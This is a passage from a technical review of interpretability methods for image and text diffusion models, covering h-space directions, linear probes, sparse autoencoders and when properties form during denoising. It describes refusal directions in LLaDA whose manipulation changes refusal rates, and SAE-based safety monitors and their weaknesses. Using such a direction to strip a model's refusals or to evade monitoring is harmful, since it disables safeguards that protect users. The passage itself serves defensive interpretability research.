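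These directions stayed similar across denoising steps in models trained on faces or flowers, but not in one trained on ImageNet. As generation proceeded, the directions for different images also grew further apart, and the prompt influenced them less. A direction found on uniform data may therefore work in fewer cases than it first appears to.

The two Jacobians differ in how well they transfer to text. Park and colleagues' edit changes the input, so it fails on discrete tokens, but derivatives with respect to hidden states can still be computed. A researcher could replace the predicted noise with the token scores at masked positions and find the hidden-state shifts that change those scores most. PCA would run without modification, but its largest components might reflect the mask rate or token position, so meaningful directions could be among the smaller components.

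### Directions from prompts

Someone still has to look at the images to work out what an unsupervised direction means. *SCALEX* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2025) avoids this by taking directions from prompts. Subtracting the h-space activations for "a doctor" from those for "a female doctor" could give such a direction, but these activations are noisy and depend heavily on the timestep. *SCALEX* therefore uses an add-on that lets Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image model, predict the finished image in a single pass, and records the activations from that pass.

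This qualifies the consistency Kwon and colleagues reported. A fixed vector can have the same effect at many steps even if the activations it is added to vary considerably. But a single probe needs those activations to be stable across steps, so a direction that works for steering at every step may still require a different probe at each one.

Zeng and colleagues used their vectors to measure gender bias:

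Δ = d(h_female, h_neutral) − d(h_male, h_neutral)

where d is the cosine distance. A positive Δ means that the neutral prompt is closer to the male version. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, "pilot" had a Δ of 0.047, and under 2% of the images from the neutral prompt showed a woman, according to CLIP. "Teacher" had a Δ of almost exactly 0, and 58% of its images showed a woman. The match is imperfect. "Doctor" scored as slightly more male than "chef" (0.017 against 0.014), although 45% of the doctors and only 12% of the chefs were women. The scores were fairly stable under rewording, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.92 between the basic "female/male" phrasing and five alternatives.

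The same comparison might be useful in text, for instance to test whether a model represents an ambiguous request more like its harmful version or its harmless one. However, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the U-Net's narrow layer, and they leave transformers to future work.

### A safety vector for images

*Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used h-space to make a model generate fewer harmful images. Li and colleagues learn a vector from images that the model generates itself, because PCA may never find a direction for nudity or violence, and supervised methods need a labelled dataset or a classifier for each concept.

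To find a vector for "female", they generate 1,000 images from a prompt such as "a photo of a woman". They then add noise to these images and have the model remove it with the prompt "a photo of a person", while adding a trainable vector c to the h-space activations. Training minimises

Σ ‖e − e_θ(x_t, t, neutral prompt, c)‖²

over images and timesteps. The model's weights are frozen and the prompt no longer mentions gender, so the only way to reduce the error is for c to supply the missing information.

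To make outputs safer, they generated images from the prompt "a gorgeous person" while instructing the model to avoid "sexual" content, then learned a vector that reproduced these images without that instruction. This worked better than learning a vector for sexual content and subtracting it, so h-space isn't perfectly linear, and the opposite of a harmful direction is not necessarily the best safe one. A single vector for "safety" was difficult to learn, so the final version adds one vector against sexual content and one against violence.

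Li and colleagues tested the vectors on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, generating five images for each. The share of images that automatic classifiers flagged fell from 41% to 27%. Adding the vectors to a method that guides generation away from unsafe content reduced the flagged share from 20% to 16%. In a model whose weights had already been altered to erase nudity, it fell from 32% to 27%. Image quality declined slightly, with the FID score rising from 14.1 to 16.0. The guidance method alone did better than the vectors alone, so the vectors are most useful as an addition to other methods.

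Training optimized these vectors for their effect on the images. Their success shows that the network responds to them, but the model may not normally use the same directions when it generates images.

### Probing for depth and foreground

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, asked whether Stable Diffusion, which was trained without depth information, represents the layout of the scene it is drawing. They probed the self-attention layers, where each location in the image has its own vector, instead of the narrow layer. A preliminary study had found weaker depth information in convolutional layers.

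Chen and colleagues generated images in 15 denoising steps and kept 617, 246 for training and 371 for testing. Other models labelled the foreground object and the depth at every pixel of the finished images. For each of the 16 self-attention layers at each step, Chen and colleagues trained one linear probe to find the foreground and another to estimate depth. They scored the depth probes by average error and the foreground probes by Dice overlap, which is 1 when the predicted and labelled regions match exactly and 0 when they don't overlap.

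| Activations | Foreground overlap (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained denoiser, step 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Trained denoiser, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Image decoder, step 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Image decoder, step 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Untrained denoiser, best at step 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The untrained network controls for what a probe could learn from random features. The image decoder, which turns the compressed image into pixels, controls for what is visible in the partly denoised image. At step 5, a probe can find the foreground from the denoiser's activations almost as well as at the end, but it finds very little from the decoder's. A probe can find an outline of the foreground as early as the second step.

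Chen and colleagues then tested whether the network uses this information. They chose a new place for the foreground object and adjusted the activations during the first five steps until the probe located it there. The prompt and starting noise stayed the same. The median overlap between the chosen place and the object in the finished image was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for a null baseline. Editing the depth map worked too, reducing the median error from 1.02 to 0.63.

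This is a better template for text than most h-space work because it needs no narrow layer. Text experiments can also copy its controls. For a safety probe, an untrained LLaDA would replace the untrained denoiser, and a text classifier that sees only the visible part of the reply would replace the decoder.

### Why a text transformer has no narrow layer

Kwon and colleagues' U-Net narrows from about 8.4 million activations at its widest layers to 32,768 at its narrowest, a factor of 256. Skip connections carry the fine detail, so the narrowest layer can mainly represent overall content, which helps explain why directions there tend to have meanings.

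LLaDA has no comparable reduction. With a 20-token prompt and a 128-token reply, each of its 32 layers outputs 148 × 4,096 = 606,208 numbers, so the architecture doesn't force any one layer to summarise the reply.

Positions in text are also less comparable from one sample to the next. In a model of centred faces, the cells near the bottom of the h-space grid usually cover the mouth, so one large vector can contain a different change for each part of the face. In text, the twelfth token of a reply could be anything, and replies vary in length, so a direction is usually a vector for a single position. The three main substitutes for the narrow layer are the fixed tokens around a prompt, an average over the reply, and the middle layers.

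### A refusal direction at the template tokens

Chat models wrap each request in a template of special tokens. One group marks the start of the user's turn, and another marks its end and the start of the reply. These tokens are the same for every request, so differences between their hidden states must come from the text around them. This makes the template tokens convenient places to compare prompts.

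Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) looked for a refusal direction in LLaDA-8B, LLaDA-1.5 and MMaDA in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, without replies, through each model and discarded the harmful ones that the model did not refuse. They then computed a contrastive direction for every layer and template token. LLaDA's template has six tokens before the instruction and seven after it, so its 32 layers yield 416 candidate directions. They chose one direction per model by its effect on refusal for 32 further harmful instructions and tested it on another 100. Intervening on the chosen direction strongly affected refusal in both LLaDA models, which shows that the models use it.

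Some effective directions came from tokens before the instruction. This would be impossible in an autoregressive model, because the hidden states of these tokens would be identical for every instruction and the contrastive direction would be zero. However, the best single position was after the instruction in all three models.

In the two LLaDA models, the effective directions were concentrated in the middle-to-late layers and at a few template tokens. The patterns were almost the same in both models, as expected from their shared training. In MMaDA, the effect was spread over many layers and tokens. One reason may be that MMaDA refused only 26% of the harmful test instructions without any intervention, compared with 97% and 98% for the LLaDA models. If it refused the training instructions at a similar rate, the filter would have left about 33 of the 128, making the averages less reliable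 and leaving less refusal behaviour to locate.

A direction derived from English prompts also affected refusal on Chinese prompts, and vice versa. The best directions in the two languages came from nearby layers and tokens. These results make it unlikely that the direction merely encodes particular English words.

It is less clear whether the direction encodes refusal or harmfulness, because the filter made the two coincide in the training data. The groups also came from different datasets, which may differ in length and style. The interventions show that the direction contains something that influences refusal, but this could be the model's judgement that a request is harmful.

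Shnaidman and colleagues also applied LLaDA's direction to Llama 3, an autoregressive model, and found no measurable change. They take this to mean that the representation depends on the architecture. A simpler explanation is that LLaDA and Llama 3 were trained separately. Separately trained networks can represent the same property along different axes because nothing in training aligns them. Autoregressive models also have refusal directions, and Shnaidman and colleagues adapted their method from the work that found them. Testing transfer between Qwen2.5-7B and Dream, which have a common origin, would be more informative.

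### Facts at the visible entity

Template tokens work well for a property of the whole request, but facts appear to be located elsewhere. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) traced how LLaDA-8B recalls facts such as the city in which a landmark stands. Each fact has a subject (the landmark), a relation ("is in the city of") and an object (the city).

They compared two inputs, one with only the object masked and the other with both the subject and the object masked. The model can usually recall the fact from the first input but not from the second. Guo and colleagues then copied hidden states from the first run into the second and measured how much of the lost probability returned:

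indirect effect = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

Suppose the correct city has probability 0.60 with the subject visible and 0.05 with it masked. If restoring a state raises the probability to 0.49, that state's indirect effect is (0.49 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05) = 0.8.

Restoring layers 0 to 8 at the subject's position had an indirect effect of 0.94, so this early part of the network is nearly sufficient. Guo and colleagues also restored smaller parts:

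- attention in layer 0 alone: 0.24
- the feed-forward parts of layers 1 to 8 alone: 0.78
- both together: 0.94

They then restricted what the subject could attend to in layer 0. The layer kept 84% of its attention effect when the subject could attend only to the relation, and 21% when it could attend only to its own words. Layer 0 therefore seems to combine the subject with the wording of the relation into what Guo and colleagues call a factual access state, which the next eight layers use to look up the fact. The high score for the feed-forward parts alone fits this account, because their restored outputs came from a run in which layer 0 had already combined the subject and relation.

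The process also works in reverse, with the access state forming at the city when the city is visible and the landmark is masked. The main findings also held in Dream-7B. In an autoregressive model, the subject can't attend to a relation that comes after it, so the model selects the relevant fact later, at the final position.

An access state depends on the entity, the wording of the relation and the direction of the question, so one fact corresponds to a region of hidden-state space instead of a single point. When Guo and colleagues fitted their edits to several partly masked versions of a statement, in both directions, correct answers to reversed questions rose from 22% to 63% in LLaDA. Methods designed for autoregressive models gained less than three percentage points. A probe for an unlearned fact should likewise cover several wordings and both directions, or it may miss a fact that remains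 accessible through another question.

The tracing also shows that restoring layers in groups can mislead about where information is located. When Guo and colleagues restored ten adjacent layers at a time, a second peak appeared around layers 18 to 25, but restoring those layers one by one produced effects of at most about 0.03 each. The peak was a sum of many small contributions, not a second place where the model looks up facts.

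### Middle layers and averaged replies

The U-Net's middle layer is also its narrowest, which isn't true of the middle layer in a text transformer. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, examined what LLaDA's layers do as the model solves arithmetic word problems. The hidden states of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, so most layers make small adjustments. The change from the input embeddings to the first layer was much larger. Token predictions decoded from early layers' hidden states barely matched the final text, but predictions from later layers got steadily better, even at masked positions.

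Zhong and colleagues also removed layers and measured the share of problems that the model still solved:

| Layers removed | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| One (average over choices) | 61% |
| Two adjacent (average) | 49% |
| Four adjacent (average) | 29% |
| Layers 1–4 | 0% |
| Layers 15–18 | 30% |
| Layers 29–32 | 10% |

No single middle layer was essential. The attention part of the first layer was the most sensitive component, which agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that the first layer (their layer 0) combines the subject and the relation. These diagnostics used only ten problems, so a difference of 10 percentage points in the rows for specific layers is a single problem. Still, the results give no reason to expect that text models have one uniquely suitable layer, as the U-Net does. Refusal directions work best in the middle-to-late layers and factual recall depends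 on the earliest ones, so researchers have to search the layers separately for each property.

Averaging the hidden states over all reply positions gives one fixed-size vector that, like h-space, covers the whole output. But averaging dilutes local information. If a property adds 1 to the score at 5 of 128 positions and nothing elsewhere, the average rises by only 0.04. Guo and colleagues found a similar effect in a search task with questions about two entities. A single averaged vector usually retrieved the evidence for only one of them, while separate vectors at the two entities could retrieve both.

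In LLaDA, a 20-token refusal in a 128-token reply leaves room for 108 end-of-text markers, so the average over positions mostly reflects the markers. If compliant replies are longer, a probe on these averages could separate them from refusals by length alone. Averaging masked positions, visible words and end-of-text markers separately would reduce this risk.

The reply may also be the wrong place to look for some properties. Shnaidman and colleagues found that, in LLaDA, the refusal direction had most of its effect at prompt positions and considerably less at reply positions.

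### Which h-space properties hold in text

Homogeneity holds fairly well for refusal, since one vector affected LLaDA's behaviour across test requests in two languages and ten categories, including malware, fraud and harassment. Homogeneity doesn't hold in the same way for facts, because the access state changes with the wording of the question.

There is less evidence on linearity. Shnaidman and colleagues' main experiments applied the direction at a fixed strength, so they don't show whether refusal changes gradually or what happens when a second direction is added. Discrete words also make gradual changes harder to see. In the forged-signature example, the model gave "cannot" a probability of 0.60. If "can" had a probability of 0.30, raising it relative to "cannot" by less than a factor of two would leave the top guess unchanged. Measuring these probabilities would reveal changes that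 don't appear in finished replies.

Shnaidman and colleagues mainly compared against the unmodified model and prompt-based attacks, which doesn't show how robust the model is to random shifts. The nearest evidence comes from Catruna and Radoi, who used random directions as a control in their small masked models.

The best evidence that a semantic direction stays consistent across denoising steps is LLaDA's refusal direction. It came from prompts without any reply, but it still worked while the model was generating one, when masks and words followed the prompt. However, it has most of its influence in the early steps. Its weaker effect later could mean that the direction has changed or that the reply is already settled.

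Zhong and colleagues found that final-layer hidden states had a cosine similarity of about 0.96 to 0.99 between consecutive steps. Much of this similarity is expected, because the model filled 128 positions in 64 steps, or about two tokens per step. High similarity also doesn't rule out a safety-relevant change. If two states of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.97, the second has a component perpendicular to the first that is 24% of its length, which could easily contain a refusal signal. Tracking the product d · h from the first step to the last, where d is a fixed refusal direction and h is the hidden state, would test consistency more directly.

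Zhong and colleagues also gave LLaDA access to the previous step's final hidden states, which it normally discards. After fine-tuning with this addition, LLaDA solved 83.5% of the arithmetic problems instead of 78.6%. Training only the new components gave 80.1%, so part of the larger gain may come from fine-tuning the rest of the model. In a model modified this way, as in DiffusionGemma, a steering edit could carry over directly to the next step.

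## Sparse features in image and text models

LLaDA's refusal direction may mix refusal with harmfulness, because the two coincided in the data used to find it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might separate them, since it learns its features without labels. Researchers applied SAEs to image diffusion models before text diffusion models. With image models, they could check a feature by looking at how it changed the pictures.

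### Single features in image models

Kwon and colleagues' h-space edits change images reliably, but *CASL* (2026) argues that such methods give little insight into how activations correspond to concepts people recognise. In *H-Space Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Ijishakin, Ang and colleagues used SAEs to find directions in h-space. They reported that changing one feature at one denoising step was enough to alter the image meaningfully, whereas Kwon and colleagues had applied their edits throughout the first half of generation.

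Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, studied SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion that needs only one to four denoising steps. Its U-Net has 11 transformer blocks that use the prompt. They trained SAEs on the four blocks with the most influence on the image, using the update each block adds to the hidden states rather than the states themselves. Each block works on a 16 × 16 grid, so generating images from 1.5 million prompts gave 384 million training vectors per block. Their best SAEs have 5,120 features and keep 160 active at each location.

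To test the features, they generated pairs of images from the same starting noise and nearly identical prompts, such as one asking for a pig and one for a bunny. They located the animal in each image and ranked the features by how much more active they were in one animal than in the other. (SAeUron, an SAE method for erasing concepts from image models, ranks features similarly.) They then regenerated one image while subtracting its animal's most distinctive features and adding those of the other animal.

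In eight of nine kinds of edit, using SAE features produced images that matched the new prompt better than using individual neurons or whole activations did, for the same amount of change to the image. The exception was deleting an object, where the object sometimes moved elsewhere instead of disappearing. Each kind of edit had only 20 to 47 pairs. Transferring whole activations was also highly effective, and the SAE edits approached its results as they included more features. The SAE's main advantage was therefore finer control, and a researcher who only wants a strong effect may not need an SAE.

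The U-Net's middle block had little influence on these edits, although h-space comes from the middle of earlier U-Nets. All four blocks here use the same 16 × 16 grid, so the middle one is no narrower than its neighbours. This supports the idea that the narrowing, more than the central position, made h-space special.

Surkov and colleagues also tested whether features activate when their labels suggest they should. For one block, GPT-4o labelled each feature from images that activated it. The researchers then generated images from the 100 prompts closest in meaning to each label. The feature was active in at least part of the image 60% of the time, compared with 6% for a random baseline. The labels were informative, but an inactive feature was weak evidence that the concept was absent. For a safety monitor, this limitation matters more than whether the label fits the images that activate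 the feature most strongly.

Classifier-free guidance complicates such edits. Suppose a feature adds the same shift δ to the predictions with and without the prompt. The guided prediction then changes by

(1 + w) · δ − w · δ = δ

so guidance doesn't amplify the edit. Surkov and colleagues instead add the feature in the pass with the prompt and subtract it in the pass without, which gives (1 + 2w) · δ. With w = 4, the shift is nine times as large. LLaDA's guidance combines log-probabilities in the same way, so steering experiments that use it should state which of the two passes they edit.

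### Layers and denoising steps

In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025) trained a separate SAE for each layer and denoising step they examined. They averaged the activations over each image and kept 32 features active. To measure how closely features follow image classes, they computed the standard deviation of the class numbers of the ten images that activated each feature most. A lower value suggests that a feature is more specific to one class. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

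| Layer | Pet breeds | Caltech-101 (varied objects) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowest layer | 9.48 | 9.35 | 25.35 |
| First expanding block | 9.90 | 15.65 | 29.10 |
| Second expanding block | 8.59 | 21.33 | 34.3 |
| Third expanding block | 9.67 | 25.61 | 36.38 |

The narrowest layer is best for separating elephants from ships, but a later layer works better for telling dog breeds apart. The best diffusion step also depends on the task. Nearly clean images work best for pets, and somewhat noisier ones work best for Caltech-101. The purity measure is crude because it treats arbitrary class numbers as quantities, so a feature that mixes breeds 3 and 4 looks purer than one that mixes breeds 3 and 30. However, small classifiers trained on the same activations also did better on pets at the later layer, with 89% accuracy at the second expanding block compared with 70% at the narrowest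 layer.

Block 14 of a diffusion transformer gave the most breed-specific features of the five blocks tested, and a classifier at that block also reached 89%. A constant-width network can therefore hold class information as accessibly as a U-Net does, which is encouraging for text models.

Training a new SAE for every step is expensive. Surkov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on one-step generation still reconstructed activations well in four-step generation, and even in the 20-step base model. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, train one SAE per layer for all steps, but let it adapt to the timestep t:

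x_mod = x · (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

A small network computes the scale and shift, so the SAE can adjust for activations that are larger or centred differently at some steps. The preprint by Huang and colleagues also lists a loss term that penalises abrupt feature changes between neighbouring steps. They trained on 80,000 image–prompt pairs for each of the 28 layers of PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer, using 73,728 SAE features with 5% of them active.

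The timestep adjustment reduced the average squared error on new images from 0.0126 to 0.0102, but barely changed the cosine similarity between original and reconstruction (0.962 to 0.964). Without the adjustment, training on a random sixteenth of the image positions improved the similarity more, from 0.935 to 0.962. So one dictionary can work reasonably well across many noise levels even without receiving the timestep. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) trains on whole sequences of activations. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz et al., 2025) uses SAE features to follow a scene as it forms.

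Huang and colleagues also replaced activations with their SAE reconstructions during generation. This raised the FID score from 7.30 to 10.49 at block 4, but only to 7.34 at the final block. To test a safety application, they edited features in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which reduced the share of unsafe images on a test set from 17.8% to 0.64% but raised FID from 16.4 to 19.7. An existing erasure method, RECE, reached 0.80% with an FID of 17.0, so the SAE blocked slightly more unsafe images but reduced image quality more. The SAE's advantage is that researchers can inspect the features it changes.

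### Training SAEs on masked text

Wang and colleagues adapted the method to Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B in *DLM-Scope*. They train each SAE as follows:

1. Take a text from the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text.
2. Draw a mask rate between 0 and 1 and mask tokens at random.
3. Run the denoiser once and record the hidden states at one layer.
4. Keep only the states at masked positions, or only those at visible positions.
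5. Train an SAE to reconstruct these states from their K strongest features.

The SAEs cover six layers per model: 1, 5, 10, 14, 23 and 27 in Dream, and 1, 6, 11, 16, 26 and 30 in LLaDA. With six settings of K, this makes 36 SAEs per model, each trained on 150 million tokens. Similar SAEs trained on two autoregressive models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, serve as a comparison.

They scored the SAEs in two ways. Explained variance measures how close the reconstruction ĥ is to the original state h:

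EV = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h‖²)

The score rose with K in every layer, and deep layers needed more active features to reach the same score. However, the formula divides by the average squared length of the states instead of their variation around the mean. If a component common to all states makes up 80% of that squared length, an SAE that always outputs this component scores 0.8 without distinguishing any two states. Masked positions all enter the network with the same embedding, so their early states may well share a large component.

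The other score is the change in loss when the reconstruction replaces the original state and the denoiser finishes its pass:

ΔL = L(with ĥ) − L(with h)

A positive ΔL means that the reconstruction lost something the model needed for predicting hidden tokens.

### Why an imperfect copy can lower the loss

In early layers with small K, ΔL was negative, meaning that replacing hidden states with rough reconstructions lowered the models' loss on predicting masked tokens. Wang and colleagues found this effect in both Dream and LLaDA but don't explain it. It was absent or much weaker in the autoregressive models.

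The SAE may have this effect because it filters out noise. A masked position in an early layer has only begun to gather content from the rest of the text, and some of that content may be unhelpful. An SAE with few active features keeps the common patterns and drops the rest. This would explain why the effect appears at small K and disappears in deeper layers, where the dropped details matter for choosing a word.

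The reconstruction might also just make the model less confident. Suppose the denoiser gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 at half of the masked positions and 0.001 at the other half. The average cross-entropy is 3.46. If the SAE changes these probabilities to 0.90 and 0.01, the loss falls to 2.36, even though the model may not get any more top guesses right. Comparing top-guess accuracy before and after insertion would help separate these explanations. Another control would pull each state towards the mean without an SAE. If that lowered the loss as much, the learned features would not be responsible.

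Either way, a negative ΔL doesn't mean the reconstruction is faithful. An auditor wants to know what the original model computes, and a reconstruction that improves the model has changed it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and altered predictions would be a better measure, because it is positive whenever they differ, even if the altered predictions are better.

In the image results, by contrast, Huang and colleagues' reconstructions did the most damage in an early layer. The measurements differ, though, because image quality reflects errors accumulated over a whole generation, while ΔL covers a single pass. Measuring the quality of complete replies with an SAE inserted at every step would make the comparison fairer.

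### Steering against autoregressive models

Wang and colleagues tested steering on neutral openings such as "Findings show that". For each feature they generated 30 tokens, in 30 denoising steps for the diffusion models, with and without adding the feature's direction. They combined two measurements:

S = C + 0.3 · P

C is the increase in how strongly the text expresses the feature's concept. P is the relative fall in perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is to a language model, so P is negative when steering makes the text less fluent. The table shows S for SAEs with 80 active features.

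| Layer | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream, SAE trained on visible positions | Dream, SAE trained on masked positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Dream did better than Qwen in every layer except 14, and the gap was largest in layer 27, where steering Qwen hardly worked. Comparing each model's best layer is more informative, and on that measure Dream scored 0.38 and Qwen 0.15. In layer 26, LLaDA scored 0.20 and 0.17 with its two kinds of SAE, against 0.04 for LLaMA. In layer 1, LLaMA scored −2.29 because steering multiplied its perplexity by about nine.

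These scores don't show that features in diffusion models are inherently easier to steer. The strength settings covered the same range in both kinds of model, but in Dream the edit applies to all positions at every step, so 30 reply positions and 30 steps give 900 edited states. An autoregressive model that receives the edit once per new token has only 30. Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of fluency, since repetitive text can be highly predictable. In Wang and colleagues' examples, steering with only ten denoising steps made the text repeat words related to the feature.

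The evaluation also lacks a comparison with simpler directions. Part of it follows AxBench, a benchmark on which simple baselines outperformed SAEs at steering autoregressive models, but Wang and colleagues compare SAEs only with other SAEs. Testing a difference-of-means direction and a random direction of the same length would show how much the dictionary contributes. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, also criticise the schedule, reporting that equal steering at every step lowers text quality because properties form at different times.

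### Which positions and mask rates to use

An auditor who wants to examine the reply before it appears needs an SAE that works at masked positions. An SAE trained on visible positions is the natural choice for the prompt and the template tokens, where LLaDA's refusal direction is most effective. An audit that covers all of these positions would probably need both SAEs.

The two kinds of SAE differ in more than position. Wang and colleagues describe treating each token position as one training example. If mask rates are uniform and all positions count equally, heavily masked texts supply more of the masked examples. The average mask rate behind a masked-position example is then

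∫ t² dt / ∫ t dt = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For visible positions it is 1/3. A difference between the two dictionaries could therefore come from the mask rate instead of the position. Balancing the examples by mask rate would remove this confound.

The steering results suggest that feature directions carry over between visible and masked positions. Wang and colleagues steered LLaDA only at masked positions, yet in layer 26 the SAE trained on visible positions scored slightly higher than the one trained on masked positions. The results are weaker evidence that monitoring would carry over, because steering uses only a feature's direction and a monitor also needs the encoder to detect when the feature is present.

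It is also unclear how well one dictionary covers all mask rates. Wang and colleagues, like Zhou and colleagues, mix many mask rates in training, but a dictionary with a good average score can still fail at particular rates. One likely place for failure is the start of a chat, where the prompt is fully visible and the reply fully masked, a pattern that random masking of a 2,048-token text almost never produces. Huang and colleagues' SAE takes the timestep as an input. LLaDA has no timestep input, but its SAE could take the mask rate instead, which is easy to compute. Reporting reconstruction error separately for empty, half-filled and nearly complete replies would show whether this is necessary.

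Researchers must also choose whether to steer all positions or only the masked ones. Editing only masked positions confines direct changes to words that are still undecided. The edit also weakens as the reply fills in, because fewer positions remain masked. If the model reveals one token per step in a 30-token reply, the edit covers 30 positions at the first step and one at the last. Editing all positions can also change how the model represents the prompt. Wang and colleagues steered all positions in Dream and only masked ones in LLaDA, so they didn't compare the two choices within one model. The choice could matter a great deal for refusal. Shnaidman and colleagues found that their direction worked mainly through the prompt, so editing only masked reply positions might have little effect even if the feature is correct.

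Features at a position can also change after its word is revealed, because the position still attends to words that appear later. Wang and colleagues tracked Dream's features on 800 arithmetic problems, revealing one token per step. Dream solved 8% of the problems when tokens were revealed in random order, and 56% and 59% under two confidence-based orders. Under the confidence-based orders, features at masked positions changed more at first and then settled, and features in deep layers kept changing after their words appeared. The strongest feature at each position was mostly stable under all three orders. A monitor that reads a position only once, when its word appears, could miss later changes among the weaker features.

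### Reuse after instruction tuning

Training a grid of SAEs for every new version of a model takes a lot of compute, so Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs from Dream's base model work on its instruction-tuned version. They inserted SAEs trained on each version into the tuned model. From layer 1 to layer 23, both changed the loss by almost the same amount. In layer 27, the base model's SAE increased the loss on replies to instructions much more than the tuned model's SAE did.

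This limits the best steering result, since Dream's highest scores came from the one layer where reuse fails. Refusal directions in LLaDA work best in middle-to-late layers, where reuse is more promising. But LLaDA is a different model, and similar losses don't guarantee that an SAE preserves refusal. A small part of the hidden state could control refusal while barely affecting the average loss on ordinary text.

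Researchers could test this by computing d · h for harmful and harmless prompts, where d is the refusal direction, and then repeating the calculation with the reconstruction ĥ. If the gap between the two groups shrinks from 10 to 2, the SAE has lost 80% of the signal, however high its explained variance. The same test on LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5 would show whether one dictionary can track what preference training changed.

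### Feature labels and safety audits

Wang and colleagues label features automatically with GPT-4o-mini, which reads the passages that activate a feature most and writes a one-sentence description of the pattern. The model then uses this description to predict which of several unmarked passages activate the feature, and its accuracy is the score.

A feature for the letters "ht" scored 1.00, and one for the Internet of Things scored 0.93. A feature for single-letter variables in mathematical formulas scored 0.71, but only 4 of the 14 test passages activated it, so predicting that none did would also have scored 10/14 = 0.71. Precision and recall would be more informative than accuracy, especially for safety features, which should be inactive on most text. At masked positions, a label must also specify whether the feature responds to the visible surroundings or to the word the model predicts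 there.

Wang and colleagues describe no example features related to harmful requests, refusal or deception, and Zhou and colleagues studied sentiment, topic and style. The training data may partly explain this gap. The forum post *Domain specific SAEs* points out that researchers usually train on general web text and then check whether any safety-relevant features appear. The Common Pile is unlikely to contain many harmful chat requests followed by refusals, and a dictionary of 16,000 features has limited room for rare patterns. An obvious next step would be to add such conversations to the training data.

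One concept may not correspond to one feature. In *SAEmnesia*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) note that image SAEs can spread a concept over several features, so removing it requires an extensive search. They train with labelled concepts to encourage a single feature for each. This makes features easier to find, but someone has to name the concepts first, which SAEs are partly meant to avoid. Refusal in a text model could likewise be spread over several related features, so it could keep working after an auditor switches off one of them.

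With a suitable dictionary, an auditor could compare matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests to find the features that differ most, as Surkov and colleagues did for pairs of images. Some features might respond to violence, others to the wording of commands or to the model's usual apology. A single contrastive direction combines all of these, so separating them would help show whether a detector relies on harm or on the style of the dataset. Jailbreaks that the model answers would help distinguish harmfulness features from refusal features, because only the harmfulness features should stay active on them.

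The auditor could then watch the same features at masked positions to see whether a harmful reply is forming before its words appear, and steer those features to check whether they affect the reply. For early warning, the baseline is a linear probe trained on the same states. An SAE that detects no more harmful replies than the probe could still be useful if its features explain the probe's mistakes.

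## What each denoising step decides

A probe or sparse autoencoder that reads masked positions can give early warning only after the property it detects has formed and before the harmful words appear. Once they appear, an ordinary text filter could catch them. Image researchers have worked out roughly when different properties form during denoising, and several groups have since tried to do the same for text.

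### Why images settle from coarse to fine

Researchers usually express the noise level at a step as a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the power of the clean image by the power of the noise:

SNR(t) = a_t / (1 − a_t)

Suppose this ratio is 0.01. The clean image's contribution to a pixel is then a tenth the size of the noise, so a single pixel reveals almost nothing. But averaging a 32 × 32 patch of roughly uniform colour divides the noise by 32 and leaves the colour unchanged, which makes the colour about 3.2 times as large as the remaining noise. The denoiser can therefore recover large areas of colour at noise levels that hide an eyelash, which covers too few pixels to average. Generation starts from pure noise and has no clean image to recover, but the denoiser was trained to recover clean images, so its predictions also settle large areas of colour before fine detail.

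Choi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Prioritized Training of Diffusion Models*, measured where the transitions fall. They added noise to a photograph, let a trained model remove it, and compared the result with the original. When the signal-to-noise ratio was below 0.01, the two images shared only coarse attributes such as colour scheme. Between 0.01 and 1 they also shared recognisable content, and above 1 they looked identical. They call these ranges the coarse, content and clean-up stages. On Ho and colleagues' 1,000-step schedule, the boundaries fall near steps 675 and 260, so the last 260 or so steps, about a quarter of generation, go into details that people can hardly see.

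If the model learns little about content from the clean-up stage, training should give that stage less weight. Choi and colleagues divided the standard weight by (1 + SNR)^γ, with γ set to 0.5 or 1. With γ = 1, an SNR of 0.01 leaves the weight almost unchanged, while an SNR of 100 divides it by 101. FID improved from 7.86 to 6.92 on a large set of faces and from 10.26 to 6.32 on birds. These results are indirect evidence for the three stages, since a better weighting could have helped for other reasons.

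*eDiff-I* (2022) reports that image generation relies heavily on the prompt early in sampling and hardly at all later. It trained one denoiser, split it into several copies, and trained each copy further for its own part of the process. Images then matched their prompts better with the same amount of computation. Because the copies have different weights, a direction found in the early denoiser needs to be tested again in the late one. LLaDA, by contrast, uses the same weights at every mask rate.

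### Composition, style and texture
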